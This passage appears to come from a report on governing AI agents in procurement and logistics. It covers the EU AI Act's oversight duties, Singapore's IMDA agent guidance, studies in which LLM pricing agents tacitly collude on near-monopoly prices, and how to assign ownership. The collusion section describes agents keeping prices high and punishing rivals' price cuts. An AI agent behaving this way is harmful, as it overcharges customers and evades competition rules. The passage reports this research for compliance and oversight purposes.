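| Acting as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment | Yes |

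The duties for the product in the last row start on 2 August 2028, and those for the other high-risk uses on 2 December 2027. Both dates are later than the EU first planned.

Software that sends the nearest available driver may fall outside the Act, while software that gives the best routes to the drivers with the highest ratings probably falls within it. Adding one feature could therefore bring part of a company's logistics system under the high-risk rules. Keeping staff assignments in a separate system would make it easier to tell which rules apply.

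Even where it applies, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for signs of trouble, override its output and stop it. Under the Act, overseers should also be aware of their tendency to trust automated output too much. Approving a campaign and handling its exceptions could meet these requirements if the overseers have enough information and a working way to stop the system, but nobody has yet tested this in court.

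Singapore's framework addresses agents more directly, though it is guidance, not law. The government launched it in January 2026 and updated it in May. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes or irreversible actions, purchases above an amount the user sets, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests having a person review and edit an agent's plan before the agent carries it out.

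This supports approving plans and checkpoints, and by extension campaigns, although IMDA doesn't discuss a single approval covering hundreds of supplier negotiations. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. If a company applied these examples literally, they would cover every purchase order.

One of IMDA's case studies shows a more workable approach. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on the harm an error could do, whether the company could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles the safest 60 percent without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10 percent. A company could sort purchases the same way, but fewer would be safe enough to go through without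 approval, because an accepted order is harder to reverse than a password reset.

### Could rival companies' agents collude?

Agents at competing firms can arrive at high prices without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent was given both firms' past prices and instructed to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. It was given no suggestion to cooperate and no indication that its rival was software.

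Prices settled above the competitive level in the main experiment, which used GPT-4 and ran each of two sets of instructions 21 times. One set repeated that the agent should protect profits, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The instructions that stressed profits led to higher prices and to total profits close to what a monopolist would earn. A company could easily change the wording of its instructions in this way without realising that it affects competition.

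The profits available in this market help explain the result. With a cost of 1 per unit, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. A firm earns about 22 per round at the first price and 34 at the second. If its rival stays at 1.92, a firm that cuts its price to 1.66 earns about 41. It gains 7 in that round, but if the rival retaliates and both fall back to the competitive price, it loses more than 11 in each later round. So undercutting doesn't pay if the firm expects even one round of retaliation.

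The agents seem to have reasoned this way. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, though these cuts faded over several rounds. The main results held when the firms used different pricing agents and when both firms used a newer model, GPT-5.2.

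Agents can coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them.

In procurement, suppliers' agents might keep their bids high, so that the buyer overpays, or rival buyers' agents might avoid bidding against each other, so that suppliers get too little. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Of these experiments, the auctions are the closest to companies competing for scarce parts or freight.

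Collusion is harder in most purchasing than it was in the pricing experiment. Companies negotiate in private, buy at irregular times and have more than one rival, so an agent can't easily tell which rival has stopped colluding or punish it. The risk is higher in repeated auctions with a few regular bidders and published results, or on a platform that shows customers what their competitors pay. In the freight simulation described earlier, buyers' agents drove prices up by converging on the same carriers, whereas colluding buyers would try to keep prices down.

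MANGO Arena's search found no messages proposing side deals. This offers little reassurance, because Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without any way to propose one.

Competition law in the US and EU mainly targets agreements and other coordination between firms. Rivals that independently watch and match each other's prices usually don't break it, which makes this kind of outcome hard to prosecute. But using software may not protect a company. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official: "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company can test its agent against copies of the agent before using it, compare how it behaves under different instructions, and keep competitors' confidential bids out of its data.

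### Who owns the result?

If each department head answers only for their own agent, nobody is responsible for the surplus when the 12,000 cartridges arrive. Each department has a defence, because planning calculated the right number, procurement ordered what planning requested, and logistics booked enough space for the order.

COSO recommends a named owner for each AI tool, with the authority to change it and accountability for the outcome. It also suggests a responsibility matrix, which lists who does each task, who answers for it, and whom to consult or inform. The owner of a cross-functional system must be someone with authority over planning, procurement and logistics, such as a chief operating officer or head of supply chain. A head of procurement named as owner could be held responsible for a bad freight decision but may not have the power to prevent another.

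The owner should answer for the combined cost, stock and late deliveries, and decide how much to spend to avoid a late delivery. Department heads can still own the parts they know best. Procurement would keep the list of approved suppliers, logistics would keep the list of carriers, and one named person would keep the product records, including pack sizes. The software team would answer for the model and its permissions. Internal auditors should check the limits and logs but not run the system, because then they would be auditing their own work.

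Budgets have to follow the same division of responsibility. If procurement pays for every surplus, its staff will press for smaller orders even when a shortage would cost the company more. Charging the surplus cartridges to the system owner's budget puts the cost with the person who can change how the three functions work together.
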